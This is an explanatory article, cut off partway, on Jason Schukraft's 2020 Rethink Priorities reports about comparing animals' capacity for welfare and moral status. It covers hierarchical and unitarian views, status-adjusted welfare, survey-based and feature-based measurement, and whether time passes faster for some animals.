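# Jason Schukraft's 2020 series on capacity for welfare and moral status

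## May 2020: two quantities inside "moral weight"

Between May and November 2020, the philosopher Jason Schukraft wrote a series of reports for Rethink Priorities, a research group, on how to compare the moral value of different kinds of animals. The series grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and effort, and appeared on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum. Schukraft split the vague question of how much an animal counts into two: how good or bad its life can be, and how much a given amount of its welfare matters compared with the same amount in another animal. The later reports cover measurement, particularly how fast time seems to pass for different animals and how intense their pleasures and pains can be.

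Schukraft's first report, *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, came out on May 18, 2020, and supplies the concepts for the rest of the series.

### The donor's problem

A donor can fund work on behalf of cows, chickens, carp, shrimp or bees, or can decide that the money would do more good for people. By a count that Schukraft called somewhat conservative, humans directly exploit more than roughly 50 million individuals a year from each of at least 33 orders of animals, across 13 classes and 6 phyla. These include pigs, quail, snails, silkworms and nematodes. Advocates already rank these animals when they choose what to work on, and they tend to put fish below mammals and birds, and insects below fish, mostly on intuition. But a ranking isn't enough to set a budget, because where the money should go depends on whether a mammal counts for twice as much as a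 fish or a thousand times as much.

Schukraft thought the ideal division of resources was worth knowing even if nobody could put it into practice soon. Suppose practical obstacles limited farmed insects to 1/300 of the animal movement's resources. Removing those obstacles would be very valuable if the insects' ideal share were 1/3, but would have almost no value if it were 1/299.

### What Muehlhauser and Kagan had offered

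Luke Muehlhauser (2017) had raised the same problem in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, which he wrote at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving. He mainly asked which beings matter morally at all, but he also imagined a fixed sum of money that could greatly improve the welfare of 10,000 rainbow trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 adult humans. He wrote that the choice depends partly on how much "moral weight" one gives to the well-being of each. He put that question outside the scope of his report but listed some candidate dimensions of moral weight in an appendix.

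He came back to it a year later in a forum post, *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight* (2018), adapted from "brainstorming" notes. For simplicity, he assumed that only the moment-by-moment character of conscious experience matters. A trout's moral weight is then the importance of ten seconds of a typical trout's experience of some injury, relative to ten seconds of a typical human's experience of the same injury. He proposed that moral weight might depend on the "clock speed" of consciousness (how many subjective moments fit into a minute), how unified the experience is, and how intense its pleasant and unpleasant parts are. With humans at 1, he gave 80% prediction intervals that someone with a certain set of intuitions might arrive at: 0.0001 to 5 for cows, 0.00005 to 10 for chickens, and 0.00001 to 13 for rainbow trout. The high ends reflect, among other things, the possibility that small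 animals have fast clock speeds, and the low ends the possibility that intensity falls off steeply in simpler brains.

The top of the chicken range is 200,000 times the bottom, so the range gives a donor little guidance. Muehlhauser also warned against multiplying such numbers by the number of animals helped, because of the two-envelope problem. Suppose a chicken is equally likely to count for a tenth of a human or ten humans. If the value of a human is fixed at 1, a chicken is worth 5.05 humans on average, but if the value of a chicken is fixed at 1, a human is worth 5.05 chickens on average. The choice of unit therefore determines whether the chicken or the human has the higher expected value.

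In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), the philosopher Shelly Kagan defends what he calls limited hierarchy, on which people count for more than animals, some animals count for more than others, and all people count equally. In a 2019 review of the book, the philosopher Jeff Sebo reports Kagan's insistence that current treatment of animals is an atrocity whether or not there is a hierarchy, so Kagan did not mean the view to excuse farming. Kagan distinguished whether a being counts at all from how much it counts. Schukraft adopted that distinction and added a careful account of capacity for welfare, which is often also called "moral weight".

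### Capacity for welfare

Schukraft defines *capacity for welfare* as the total range between the best and the worst that a subject's life can go. Welfare means whatever is good or bad for the animal in itself, not merely as a means to something else. The range need not be symmetrical, since an animal might be able to suffer a great deal but enjoy only a little.

*Realized welfare* is how well or badly a life actually goes. This is what ultimately matters, and capacity is useful because it limits how large the gains and losses could be. Some kinds of animals may have a wide range of possible welfare but spend their lives within a narrow band of it, so Schukraft tells donors to compare the welfare that an intervention would add or save, not the capacities of the animals it targets.

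The meaning of "how well a life can go" depends on which possibilities "can" includes. If we take it as given that a sow will spend her whole life in a gestation crate, a stall that barely lets her move, her life can only go badly. On that reading she has hardly any capacity for welfare, yet people think the crate is a tragedy precisely because her life could go much better. On the widest possible reading, "can" includes a god freeing the sow and giving her the reasoning powers of a superintelligent machine. If reasoning raises capacity for welfare, her life can then go spectacularly well, but that possibility doesn't help anyone decide how to treat pigs.

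A harder case, because it may be physically possible, is a pig genetically engineered to feel pleasures orders of magnitude greater than any creature has yet felt. Schukraft excludes this too, using the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's distinction between *capacity* and *potential*. An individual can exercise a capacity now, but a potential only after further development. Most adults have the potential to play a simple piece on the piano, but few have the capacity. The engineered pig is evidence, at most, that pigs have the potential for such pleasure. The same goes for a pig whose present brain would produce extreme pleasure if someone stimulated every neuron at once, as long as nothing in a pig's natural circumstances does that.

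Formally, the capacity of a subject S is the range of welfare values that S has across some set of physically possible worlds. If the set holds only the actual world, capacity is just realized welfare. If the set is too large, it includes worlds where someone has altered S beyond recognition. Schukraft wants the set to hold all and only the normal variation of species-typical animals, but admits that he does not know exactly how to define "normal variation" or "species-typical". He lets practical use settle the definitions. That is probably good enough for a donor choosing among today's animals, but it would work much less well for someone deciding what kinds of animals to breed, because that person would be choosing among the alterations that the definition leaves out.

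There is also the matter of time. *Synchronic* welfare is welfare at a moment and *diachronic* welfare is welfare over a stretch of life. An animal whose range at any moment is half as wide as another's, but which lives ten times as long, could accumulate five times as much. Schukraft works with welfare at a moment, as the more basic notion and the easier one to study, and says that anyone comparing lives saved must bring lifespans back in. (Lifespan in clock time may not be the right measure either, if time seems to pass at different speeds for different animals, which was his subject that July.)

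### What the theories of welfare imply

Whether species differ in capacity for welfare depends on what welfare consists of. Schukraft assumes *invariabilism*, the position that the same theory of welfare holds for every animal. This is compatible with flying being good for birds and not for fish, the kind of example that makes the rival position, *variabilism*, appealing. Flying is good for a bird as a means of finding food, reaching mates and escaping predators, and the same things may well be good in themselves for birds and fish. Some goods may still be out of reach for some animals, so under invariabilism species can differ in how many kinds of good they can attain, and in how much of each.

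On *objective-list* theories, welfare consists in having certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge, virtue, wisdom and pleasure, whether or not one enjoys or wants them. These theories readily imply differences between species. Octopuses are solitary and plausibly never have friends. If wisdom requires theoretical contemplation, frogs plausibly never have it, and if virtue requires moral agency, fish are not virtuous. Humans can attain the widest range of the goods on these lists, which humans wrote. When a reader asked whether there might be goods that only other animals can attain, Schukraft agreed that nothing rules them out, said he knew of no example in the literature, and conceded that these theories are open to speciesist reasoning.

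*Hedonism* identifies welfare with the balance of pleasure over pain. In its traditional form, the value of a pleasure is its intensity multiplied by its duration, so species differ in capacity if their strongest pleasures and pains differ in intensity. John Stuart Mill added a third factor, quality, and held that only humans have access to the higher pleasures. Without Mill's addition, the case for a difference depends on how a more complex mind affects feeling. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer holds that a person dying of cancer probably suffers more than a mouse dying of cancer, because the person anticipates, remembers and understands more. But understanding can also dull pain, and simpler animals may need stronger pain signals to learn from. Schukraft weighed these considerations at length in October, but says here that they concern how much animals typically suffer, not how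 much they can suffer. On that second question, Schukraft argues that physical and emotional torture together can plausibly produce more pain than physical torture alone. This step is open to doubt, because a more complex pain need not be more intense.

*Desire-fulfillment* theories, on which welfare is the satisfaction of one's desires, give the least predictable result. The philosopher Roger Crisp argued that human desires are more numerous and more complex than those of other animals. Schukraft is unconvinced. A honey bee might have a separate strong desire to visit every flower in a meadow. The number of satisfied desires also doesn't determine how well a life goes, as Derek Parfit showed with the example of an addict who craves a drug every few minutes and always gets it. A praying mantis may want to mate more strongly than any human has ever wanted anything. These points remove the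 reason for expecting humans to rank highest, though they don't show that all species are equal.

At least one theory implies that capacity for welfare is equal across species. Tatjana Višak argues that an animal fares well to the extent that it fulfills its own capacities, so a dog or a squirrel whose life goes as well as it could is as well off as a person in the same position. Schukraft therefore claims only that most plausible theories imply some differences in capacity among species. He leaves the size and direction of those differences to the details of each theory and the facts about the animals.

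### Moral standing and moral status

*Moral standing* is a yes-or-no matter. A being has it if its interests count for anything in their own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* calls this moral considerability, and says a morally considerable being is one that others can wrong. A person can damage a coffee mug but cannot wrong it. The two grounds philosophers have mostly proposed for standing are *sentience*, in the narrow sense of being able to feel pleasure and pain, and *agency*, which means having desires, plans and preferences. Schukraft thinks having both is almost certainly sufficient for standing, and sentience alone is probably sufficient. He is more doubtful about agency alone, because spiders and some computer programs would qualify under a crude enough notion of desire.

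*Moral status* is how much a being's interests or experiences matter, given that the being has moral standing. Strictly, it belongs to individuals, so "the moral status of ants" is shorthand for the status of nearly all ants, their average status, or the status of a typical ant. The main dispute is over whether moral status comes in degrees.

On the *unitarian* view it has none. Singer writes that "pains of the same intensity and duration are equally bad", whoever feels them. He can still treat a mouse and a person differently, because they may have different amounts at stake. Elizabeth Harman, another unitarian, compares the sudden, painless death of a healthy adult with that of a cat. Both lose future happiness, but only the person loses plans, the chance to shape their life and the chance to say goodbye, so the person suffers the greater harm.

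On the *hierarchical* view, moral status comes in degrees, and the same amount of welfare can be worth more in one being than in another. Kagan argues that the features underlying moral standing come in degrees and that, unless something special explains why not, beings with more of them should count for more. His list includes abstract thought, creativity, long-term planning, self-awareness and self-governance. He also argues from what fairness would require between mice and people. Critics addressed that argument and charged that his view counts the same features twice. Kagan conjectures about six levels rather than a continuous scale, because he holds that moral rules should fit the limits of those who must follow them, and ordinary people could not apply a continuous one. Schukraft points out that this leaves much open for a donor, who might get quite different advice from five levels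 than from seven, and that it matters whether each level counts for slightly more than the one below it or for ten times as much.

Kagan's argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Schukraft questions with an analogy. Age comes in degrees, and many countries let people vote only from the age of 18, but it does not follow that older voters' votes should count for more. Sentience could work the same way, as a threshold that a being either passes or does not.

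Sebo, a unitarian, objects instead to Kagan's reliance throughout on judgments about simple cases, such as whether to save a human or a fish. He argues that in such cases people are likely to underestimate both what the animal can feel and how much its feelings count. He thinks adjusting for the bias won't help, because people's sense of how far to adjust comes from the same biased intuitions. This is a good reason to distrust the cases, but it doesn't affect Kagan's abstract argument about degrees. The voting analogy is a stronger objection to that argument. Schukraft told a commenter that he was not very sympathetic to the hierarchical view himself, but that too many thoughtful people held it for him to dismiss it.

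### Status-adjusted welfare

For a measure that both camps could use, Schukraft turned to *status-adjusted welfare*:

status-adjusted welfare = amount of welfare × moral status

Moral status here is a number from 0 (no standing) to 1 (the highest status). A unitarian gives every being with standing the same status, so the measure is simply welfare, while a hierarchist uses both welfare and status. If two projects are otherwise alike, both will prefer the one with the larger total. But someone who accepts the formula and also cares about equality may accept a smaller total that is spread more fairly. Schukraft would discount separately for the chance that an animal is not sentient.

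An example with invented numbers shows how the measure works and what it leaves out. Suppose an improvement in living conditions would raise a cow's welfare by 10, and everyone agrees that a cow has a status of 1. The hierarchist believes that a mealworm would also gain 10 from a comparable improvement, but has a status of only 0.1. The unitarian believes that the mealworm has a status of 1, like every sentient being, but can feel so little that it would gain only 1.

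| | Hierarchist | Unitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement for the cow | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Comparable improvement for the mealworm | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| A cow's pain of size 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| A mealworm's pain of exactly the same size | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

They agree on the first two rows, and both would trade ten mealworms for one cow, but they disagree about the mealworm's pain in the last row. The unitarian thinks it is as bad as the cow's, and the hierarchist thinks it is a tenth as bad. If biologists established that mealworms feel as much as cows do, the unitarian would have to raise the mealworm's 1 to 10, while the hierarchist would change nothing, having already assumed this.

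### The case against the term "moral weight"

Schukraft considered calling the combined measure "moral weight" but rejected the term in a footnote, for two reasons. He thought it did not sound neutral between the two camps, since unitarianism can be informally described as "the view that rejects moral weights". The term was also ambiguous. It might mean that two individuals attach different importance to the same thing, as a person in extreme poverty and the billionaire Michael Bloomberg would to $100. Or it might mean that equally important interests count differently depending on whose they are, which is the hierarchical view.

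Michael Aird, commenting on the post, thought the first reason counted against "status-adjusted welfare". He wrote that *adjusting* welfare for status sounds like an endorsement of the hierarchical view, even if a unitarian's adjustment changes nothing. He seems right about how the phrase sounds. Aird also doubted that the two terms were rivals, because "moral weight" seemed to him to mean the factor by which welfare is multiplied, and "status-adjusted welfare" to mean the product. Schukraft replied that he was not committed to his term and thought "moral weight" was neither better nor much worse.

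Schukraft first told Aird that by "moral weight" Muehlhauser almost always meant capacity for welfare and, as an apparent unitarian, basically never meant moral status. Aird then quoted Muehlhauser's line about how much moral weight "we give" to the well-being of different creatures, which reads more like status. Schukraft looked again and conceded that Muehlhauser's post moves quickly between moral status, capacity for welfare and something like the average realized welfare of typical animals. "Frankly, it's a bit confusing," he wrote, adding in fairness that Muehlhauser had written it before Kagan's book came out.

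The invented cow and mealworm show why the two quantities are easy to confuse. Muehlhauser asked how important ten seconds of one animal's experience of an injury is, compared with ten seconds of another's. Suppose the injury affects the two animals in the same proportions as the improvement did. The hierarchist and the unitarian both answer that the mealworm's ten seconds matter a tenth as much as the cow's, the hierarchist because the mealworm has lower status and the unitarian because the mealworm feels less. A reader can't tell from the figure alone which view it reflects.

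Aird became more inclined to drop the term "moral weight" and keep Schukraft's two concepts apart. But the collected posts are still titled *Moral Weight Series* on the EA Forum, and the larger effort that followed in May 2021 was called the Moral Weight Project, according to Rethink Priorities' *The Moral Weight Project Sequence*.

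## May and June 2020: objections to the distinction and the problem of measurement

### Why anyone wants degrees of status

Unitarians can already explain why a human's death is usually worse than a mouse's, so it isn't obvious what degrees of moral status add. Kagan's answer is based on fairness. Egalitarians prefer more equal distributions of welfare, and prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* illustrates a problem for these views with a mouse whose welfare can reach at most 10 and a human whose welfare can reach 100 on the same scale. The mouse is at 9 and the human is at 10. The mouse has almost the best life a mouse can have and the human is doing terribly, but the mouse is slightly worse off in absolute terms. If we can raise either of them by one point, both views imply that we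 should help the mouse.

Tatjana Višak takes this result as evidence against any theory of welfare that predicts large differences between humans and other animals. Kagan accepts the differences in welfare and adds differences in status. He finds it "impossible to take seriously" that the inequality between mice and people is objectionable in itself. Suppose a mouse has a tenth of a human's status. One way to get Kagan's verdict is to divide the mouse's welfare level by 0.1. A mouse at 9 then compares with a human at 90, so the human at 10 is clearly worse off. Multiplying by 0.1, as status-adjusted welfare does, would turn the 9 into 0.9 and make the mouse look even worse off. Dividing doesn't always favor the human. A mouse at 4 would compare with a human at 40 and so count as worse off than a human at 60.

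Someone who simply adds up welfare doesn't face this puzzle, but neither Kagan nor Višak resolves it that way. It is also unclear what the absurdity is. Dustin Crummett observes that Kagan sometimes writes as though unitarians would in practice have to redirect huge efforts toward mice. The philosopher Nicolas Delon, commenting on Schukraft's post, thought that many other morally relevant facts might explain why we shouldn't do that, without making a mouse's interests count for less. To him, Kagan's reasoning sometimes sounded like "Come on, we're not going to help rats!" Harry Lloyd, in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, likewise argues that intuition supports Kagan's view less than it first seems to.

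### Double counting

Kagan's argument from degrees, which Peter Vallentyne shares, bases moral standing on the capacities for welfare and for rational choice. Schukraft saw a risk of double counting. Suppose an animal can gain at most a tenth as much welfare as a human. If this smaller capacity also lowers its moral status to a tenth of the human's, the best thing that could happen to the animal counts a hundredth as much as the best thing that could happen to the human. He saw no good reason for the second reduction, since the size of the animal's gains already reflects its smaller capacity.

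His solution was that capacity for welfare should not itself determine status, though many of the same features might affect both. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because if a lack of self-awareness lowers both an animal's capacity and its status, that lack still counts against the animal twice. Delon wrote that double counting seemed to be built into status-adjusted welfare. Schukraft replied with a stricter condition, that a hierarchist can avoid the problem as long as the characteristics that determine status are distinct from those that determine capacity.

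Delon accepted that, and he knew that some people value rationality or being human for its own sake. But he couldn't see why a characteristic should affect how we treat a being if it has nothing to do with what can harm or benefit that being. Michael St. Jules, another commenter and a unitarian, thought that if status did have degrees, capacity for welfare was the natural basis for them. He asked why, if autonomy counts regardless of its effect on welfare, the width of the spectrum an animal can see shouldn't count too. He would rather penalize an animal twice for something relevant to welfare than once for something irrelevant to it.

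Schukraft answered that one can be a hedonist about welfare and still think that autonomy or rationality determines status. He added that many people, including anyone who believes in retributive justice, reject the idea that only welfare matters. This position is coherent, but it makes the hierarchical view attractive mainly to people who already think something besides welfare matters in itself. Schukraft had said that he was not very sympathetic to the view, and he told Delon that double counting and arbitrariness were together "decent reasons" to reject Kagan's version. He also pointed out that even if status has degrees, humans might not have the most.

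### Capacity and actual welfare

The philosopher Oscar Horta, a unitarian, was surprised to see impartiality questioned in the post. He considered impartiality, the idea that equal interests count equally, a core idea of effective altruism. He also thought capacity for welfare had very limited use. Suppose a fish called Nemo has a lower capacity for welfare than a human called Jason, and we have to hurt one of them. If Nemo's pain would be slightly worse and nothing else differs, we should spare Nemo, because their pains matter here, not their capacities. Horta argued that capacity helps only when the animals face the same situation, which they don't in most real choices.

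Michael Plant made a similar point with invented numbers. In his example, chickens have a welfare range of -2 to +2 and cows a range of -5 to +5, but farmed chickens live at -1 on average and farmed cows at -0.5. If we can prevent a given period of either animal's life, we should prevent the chicken's, even though cows have the larger capacity for welfare.

Schukraft conceded to both that realized welfare is what ultimately matters, but he defended capacity as a guide to it where harms are severe. By his count, humans exploit five times as many taxonomic families of fish as of birds, and farming and commercial fishing plausibly put fish in some of the worst conditions they could experience. If fish differ in capacity and are all near the bottom of their range, those with more capacity are suffering more. This argument depends heavily on the animals being near the bottom of their range. With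 Plant's numbers, if farming pushed both animals to their minimum, the cow would be at -5 and the chicken at -2, and the cow would take priority.

Schukraft also gave Plant the example of honey bees. People manage more than a trillion of them at any time, and *Varroa* mites are a common problem in commercial hives. A mite attaches to a bee and slowly drains its blood and fat, and he compared the mite to a tick the size of a baseball on a human. If a bee's capacity for welfare were roughly similar to a vertebrate's, work on bees could do far more good in the long run than work on many better-known problems. Plant replied that this only moves the difficulty, because one still has to know what percentage of its capacity the bee has lost. St. Jules pointed out that even rough bounds are enough to make some choices. If one project would do X units of good and another would do between Y and Z,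 the first is better when X is above Z and the second is better when X is below Y, so more precision is needed only when X falls between Y and Z.

Horta remained worried that people would use capacity as a rule of thumb for who counts more, and would then neglect fish and invertebrates even when they suffer worse harms in greater numbers. Schukraft shared the concern about neglect but expected careful study to help. He suspected that the differences between mammals and arthropods would be too small to justify the current division of resources.

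### Whether each quantity is a single number

Setting a budget requires a single figure for each animal, which may not exist. On an objective-list theory, one animal might have a greater capacity for pleasure and friendship and another a greater capacity for wisdom, with no common scale for comparing them. The philosopher James Rachels thought that standing is always relative to a kind of treatment, so a being that can feel pain has standing with respect to torture, and an autonomous being has standing with respect to coercion. Schukraft replied that different features can call for different treatment without making standing itself relative. For example, it is usually wrong to restrict an adult's movement and usually wrong not to restrict an infant's, although both have standing. This reply defends standing as a yes-or-no property, but it doesn't show that status can be measured by a single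 number. On that question Schukraft followed Kagan, who treats status as one-dimensional as a useful simplification for now.

Even if each animal's value could be expressed as a single number, those numbers might not add up across animals. The philosopher Jean Kazez doubts that any number of squirrel lives equals one chimpanzee life, and thinks it could make sense to save one chimpanzee over a boatload of squirrels. Schukraft found this view hard to understand on reflection and gave it a low probability. If happiness is all that matters, a defender of the view would have to explain why slight happiness never adds up to great happiness, and where along the scale the break comes, since animals such as meerkats might be happier than squirrels but less happy than chimpanzees. St. Jules suggested that people's own preferences could locate the break, because some people would refuse a day of torture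 no matter how many pinpricks it would spare them. Applying this to other animals would require knowing their preferences, which are much harder to read.

### Asking people for trade-offs

Schukraft turned to measurement in his second report, *How to Measure Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status*, published on June 1, 2020. It compares two methods. In the *holistic* method, people, preferably experts, make an overall judgment, such as how many salmon they would let die to save a thousand turkeys, or which of two animals they would rather be. Most organizations already make such judgments informally, and Schukraft thought this an acceptable stopgap for groups that can't spend thousands of hours on the question.

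In March 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander asked 50 people how many animals of various kinds were worth as much as one human. A commenter called Tibbar tried to replicate the survey with 263 people. The median answers in the two surveys were far apart.

| Animals equal in value to one human | Alexander (n=50) | Tibbar (n=263) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobsters | 4,000 | 60 |
| Chickens | 500 | 25 |
| Cows | 50 | 3 |
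| Pigs | 35 | 5 |
| Elephants | 7 | 1 |
| Chimpanzees | 5 | 2 |

The results of Alexander's and Tibbar's surveys differ by a factor of 20 on chickens, and they also differ on whether a cow or a pig is worth more. Rethink Priorities ran a third survey with 490 people to find out why. Many respondents valued every animal as highly as a human, and many others put humans infinitely higher or refused the comparison. Among the rest, some placed animals close to humans and some placed them quadrillions of times lower. Of the two natural ways to analyze the data, one supported Alexander's figures and the other supported Tibbar's. When people disagree mostly about whether to make the trade at all, the median depends heavily on how the analyst treats those who refuse.

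In an earlier phone survey, the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk asked a thousand Americans whether a new technology should end the suffering of one human or of some number of farm animals, which ranged from 1 to 10,000. They concluded that the average American equates one human's suffering with that of about 11,500 farm animals, a figure extrapolated beyond the range they asked about.

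Schukraft concluded from such surveys only that many people are comfortable ranking animals, and doubted that the rankings reflect anything morally relevant. People favor large mammals, animals with big eyes, furry animals over scaly ones, and pets over comparable farmed animals. In one survey, respondents typically didn't object to killing mice and rats for medical research or pest control but did object to killing them for food, almost certainly because they found the idea of eating them unappealing. Schukraft expected zoologists' intuitions to be unreliable too, despite their greater knowledge of the animals, because nobody can check such intuitions against an independent standard. Even ranking chickens above trout may be speciesist if the ranking is based on how closely each resembles a human.

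Asking people which animal they would rather be brings in other distortions. Someone might choose a marlin over a chimpanzee because they like swimming. Kagan wrote that he wouldn't give up one day of human life for an entire extra lifetime as a fly, and inferred that a fly's life holds less than a ten-thousandth of the welfare in a human's. Schukraft calculated that, because a fruit fly lives only about 30 days, the refusal shows only that a fly's day holds less than a thirtieth of the welfare of a human day. We also can't learn much about status from the test, because status presumably makes no difference to what a life feels like. A commenter, antimonyanthony, added that he wouldn't trade days of his life for days of a very poor person's, which hardly shows that helping him is more important than helping the poor person.

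### Building an estimate from features

The *atomistic* method breaks the question into parts. Researchers first go through the philosophical literature for features that might affect capacity or status, such as self-awareness, emotional complexity and long-term planning. They then look for a measurable proxy for each feature and weight the proxies by importance. Finally, they search the scientific literature and score each kind of animal. Schukraft imagined a table of about 30 features for about 30 orders of animals, with a range of uncertainty for every entry, and estimated that it would take 5,000 to 7,000 person-hours. He thought this method would be more accurate than the holistic one, largely because other people could see and dispute each judgment behind it.

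Orders are crude units. Humans and lemurs belong to the same order, and neuron counts differ by a factor of 24 within Carnivora, the order that includes dogs and cats. When Jacob Peacock objected that orders were too broad, Schukraft agreed that families would be much better if money and time were no concern, but estimated that using families could easily add 500 to 1,000 hours of work.

Schukraft used neuron count, a seemingly convenient proxy, to show how hard it would be to find a good one. Neurons have no value in themselves, and billions of them in a jar would feel nothing. Large animals need more neurons just to move larger muscles and process larger sensory fields. A total also leaves out where the neurons are, how they connect and how fast they signal. Counting neurons in particular brain regions might be more informative, but researchers would then have to determine which regions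 matter and whether they serve the same functions in different animals.

Other features are even harder to measure. In one experiment, pigeons beat humans at recognizing rotated symbols, a task taken from a standard IQ test, which shows that a single test is weak evidence of general intelligence. Comparative cognition, which studies such abilities across species, was a young field in 2020, and its journals may favor reports of animals doing surprising things.

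The scores then need weights, for three reasons. Features can matter to different degrees within one theory of welfare, some features matter on more theories than others, and researchers may measure one feature in several ways. If intelligence has four proxies and sociability has one, weighting the proxies equally counts intelligence four times. The choice of weights can decide the result. In an invented example, an octopus scores 8 for intelligence and 2 for sociability, and an ant scores 2 and 8. With 80% of the weight on intelligence, the octopus gets 6.8 overall and the ant 3.2. With 80% on sociability, those totals swap. Schukraft thought the honest approach was to give each weight a range, but warned that the ranges might be so wide that the project would be "almost useless" to anyone making a decision.

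Fixed weights may be wrong in any case, because a property might raise a being's status only when that being also has certain other properties. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls these combination effects. For example, honey bees and cows both care for their young. If such care counts for more in animals with a greater capacity for choice, and cows have a greater capacity than bees, the same care would raise a cow's status more than a bee's. The weight on nurturing would then depend on the score for choice, and Schukraft called accounting for this "staggeringly hard". St. Jules noted that there was no particular reason to expect a simple weighted sum to approximate the moral truth. Even with a single feature, such as neuron count, researchers would have to choose between the count itself and infinitely many mathematical transformations of it.

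So the atomistic method relies on judgment too, and Peacock doubted that the two methods were worth distinguishing. St. Jules proposed hiding the species' names from the people judging the table, which would at least reduce bias toward animals with fur and big eyes. Schukraft liked the idea but expected it to be hard to carry out. He mentioned the research group AI Impacts had tried something similar the year before, asking people to judge the intelligence of two birds and two primates from anonymous descriptions of their behavior. The birds scored about as well as the primates.

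### Whether anything could check the estimates

Plant thought all this left out the main difficulty. He compared the atomistic method to a plan for reaching space that includes a spaceship but no instructions for building one. If welfare includes happiness, and happiness is subjective, no instrument measures it directly. We have intuitions about how happy a chicken can be, but he asked how we could know they are even approximately right.

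Schukraft replied that we have no direct access to other people's experiences either. Most people can describe theirs, but babies can't, and he took it as given that we know a great deal about how babies feel. We learn this by *inference to the best explanation*, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. The inference gets harder for animals less closely related to us, but in his view the difficulty is practical rather than one of principle.

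Plant agreed about babies but said this wasn't his point. He wanted a method for finding *how much* happier or unhappier one kind of animal is than another. With humans, he could assume that two people have about the same capacity and then use what they say. If someone who has both stubbed a toe and broken a leg reports that the leg was ten times worse, he can conclude that it would be ten times worse for him too. A chicken's capacity might be a tenth or a hundredth of ours, and the chicken can't tell us. St. Jules thought the problem arises between humans too, because their nervous systems also differ. Plant answered that those differences should average out, whereas nobody knows whether humans or chickens have the greater capacity.

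Plant has the stronger argument about whether we can know the size of animals' feelings, but not about whether we can know that they have feelings. Babies have human brains, so we can extend to them what we have learned from people who talk, but doing the same for chickens assumes the similarity that is in question. Schukraft had recommended Heather Browning's work on measuring animal welfare to Plant. Her later paper, *Welfare comparisons within and across species* (2023), describes the problem as *underdetermination*, meaning that the same data fit several conclusions. If one animal shows a stronger sign of distress than another, it may feel worse, or it may show the same feeling more strongly.

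Schukraft's second answer to Plant was an example from the report he was then writing. A flashing light looks steady to an animal once it flashes fast enough. If the rate at which this happens tracks how fast time seems to pass for the animal, researchers could compare humans, chickens and honey bees on one scale that bears on welfare. He thought it reasonable to spend a small fraction of the movement's resources on finding out whether proxies like this exist. The flicker rate is easy enough to measure, but Plant could still ask how we would know that it tracks experience.

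## July and August 2020: does time pass faster for some animals?

Schukraft's next two reports are about whether time passes faster for some animals than for others. In *The Subjective Experience of Time*, published on July 27, 2020, he made the general case. The second report, a week later, was about whether the flicker rate can show these differences.

### Intensity times duration

The *subjective experience of time* is how fast time seems to pass for an individual. An animal with a fast rate of experience would have more thoughts and sensations in each minute, and would see the world in something like slow motion.

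Schukraft saw no reason to treat how long a pain feels differently from how intense it feels. The same electric shock can hurt one animal more than another, and how bad it is morally depends on how much it hurts, not on the strength of the current. Likewise, if two equally intense pains last the same time by the clock, the one that feels longer should be worse. On this view the badness of a pain is its felt intensity multiplied by its felt duration. If a finch lives through three subjective moments for every one of ours, a minute of equally intense pain contains three times as much suffering for the finch. He didn't think this depended on hedonism, because every plausible theory of welfare gives some weight to experience.

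Many features that raise an animal's capacity for welfare make no difference to an ordinary day. For example, a rich emotional life may make despair possible for someone who never despairs. Felt time, by contrast, multiplies every pleasure and pain the animal actually has, so even critics who doubted that capacity for welfare was useful would need to know about it. But it adds to capacity only over a stretch of time and doesn't change welfare at a single moment.

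It is doubtful that how fast time feels to an animal affects its moral status, since this has no obvious connection to self-awareness, autonomy or most of the other features that might ground status. It would matter on views that derive status from capacity for welfare, but Michael St. Jules objected that this counts the same thing twice, and Schukraft agreed. St. Jules also pointed out that the effect could instead favor slower animals. Turtles and snails seem vulnerable because they are slow, and vulnerability might raise status.

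None of this applies when people only misjudge a duration afterwards. A dull afternoon seems to drag, but nobody sees other people moving in slow motion during it. A woman with short-term memory loss who stubs her toe still feels the pain, even though she forgets it. Schukraft suggested that asking whether a difference in felt time matters morally can help show whether it is real or illusory. That test assumes that felt duration matters, which the philosopher Andreas Mogensen disputes in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025).

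### The evidence that animals differ

People in car crashes and climbing accidents often report that time slowed down. If time really did feel slower during the event, then the felt speed of time can vary within one person, and it would be surprising if it were normally the same in every species. But in a survey of 28 fighter pilots who had ejected from their aircraft, only 15 reported the experience. Those who do report it may only remember the event as slow, because frightening events leave denser memories.

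Chess Stetson, Matthew Fiesta and David Eagleman (2007) tried to separate these explanations by having people fall 31 meters into a net at an amusement park in Dallas while trying to read digits on a device with rapidly alternating lights. If fear speeds up perception, they should have been able to read digits that alternated too fast for them on the ground. They judged their own falls to have lasted 36% longer than other people's, but they could not read the digits any better. In *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?*, Schukraft (2020) pointed out several weaknesses: the study had only 20 participants, they knew they were safe, and the researchers never asked them whether time had seemed to slow down. Hagura and colleagues (2012) found something closer to a real change in perception. While people prepared to reach for something, images seemed to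 last longer, flicker seemed slower, and they detected more letters in a rapid series.

The smallest land mammals react about 17 times faster than the largest, and some flies startle within 5 milliseconds, while a human takes 30 to 50 milliseconds to blink at a puff of air. But most such reactions are probably reflexes, like pulling a hand off a hot stove before feeling any pain. Small animals also need to react faster because their limbs move faster. Relative to movement time, the largest mammals' delays are only about twice as long as those of the smallest. Schukraft called the evidence from reaction times "rather modest".

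Schukraft found birdsong more suggestive, because birds probably hear and produce it consciously. Zebra finch calls contain sound cycles of 1.5 to 2 milliseconds, shorter than most estimates of what human hearing can resolve, and ornithologists have long said that people miss much of birdsong unless they slow the recording down. But someone who only partly knows a language also loses track of fast speech. Native speakers follow it easily because they process it better, not because they hear it in slow motion, and the same might be true of finches.

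Schukraft listed 13 possible proxies for felt time in three groups:

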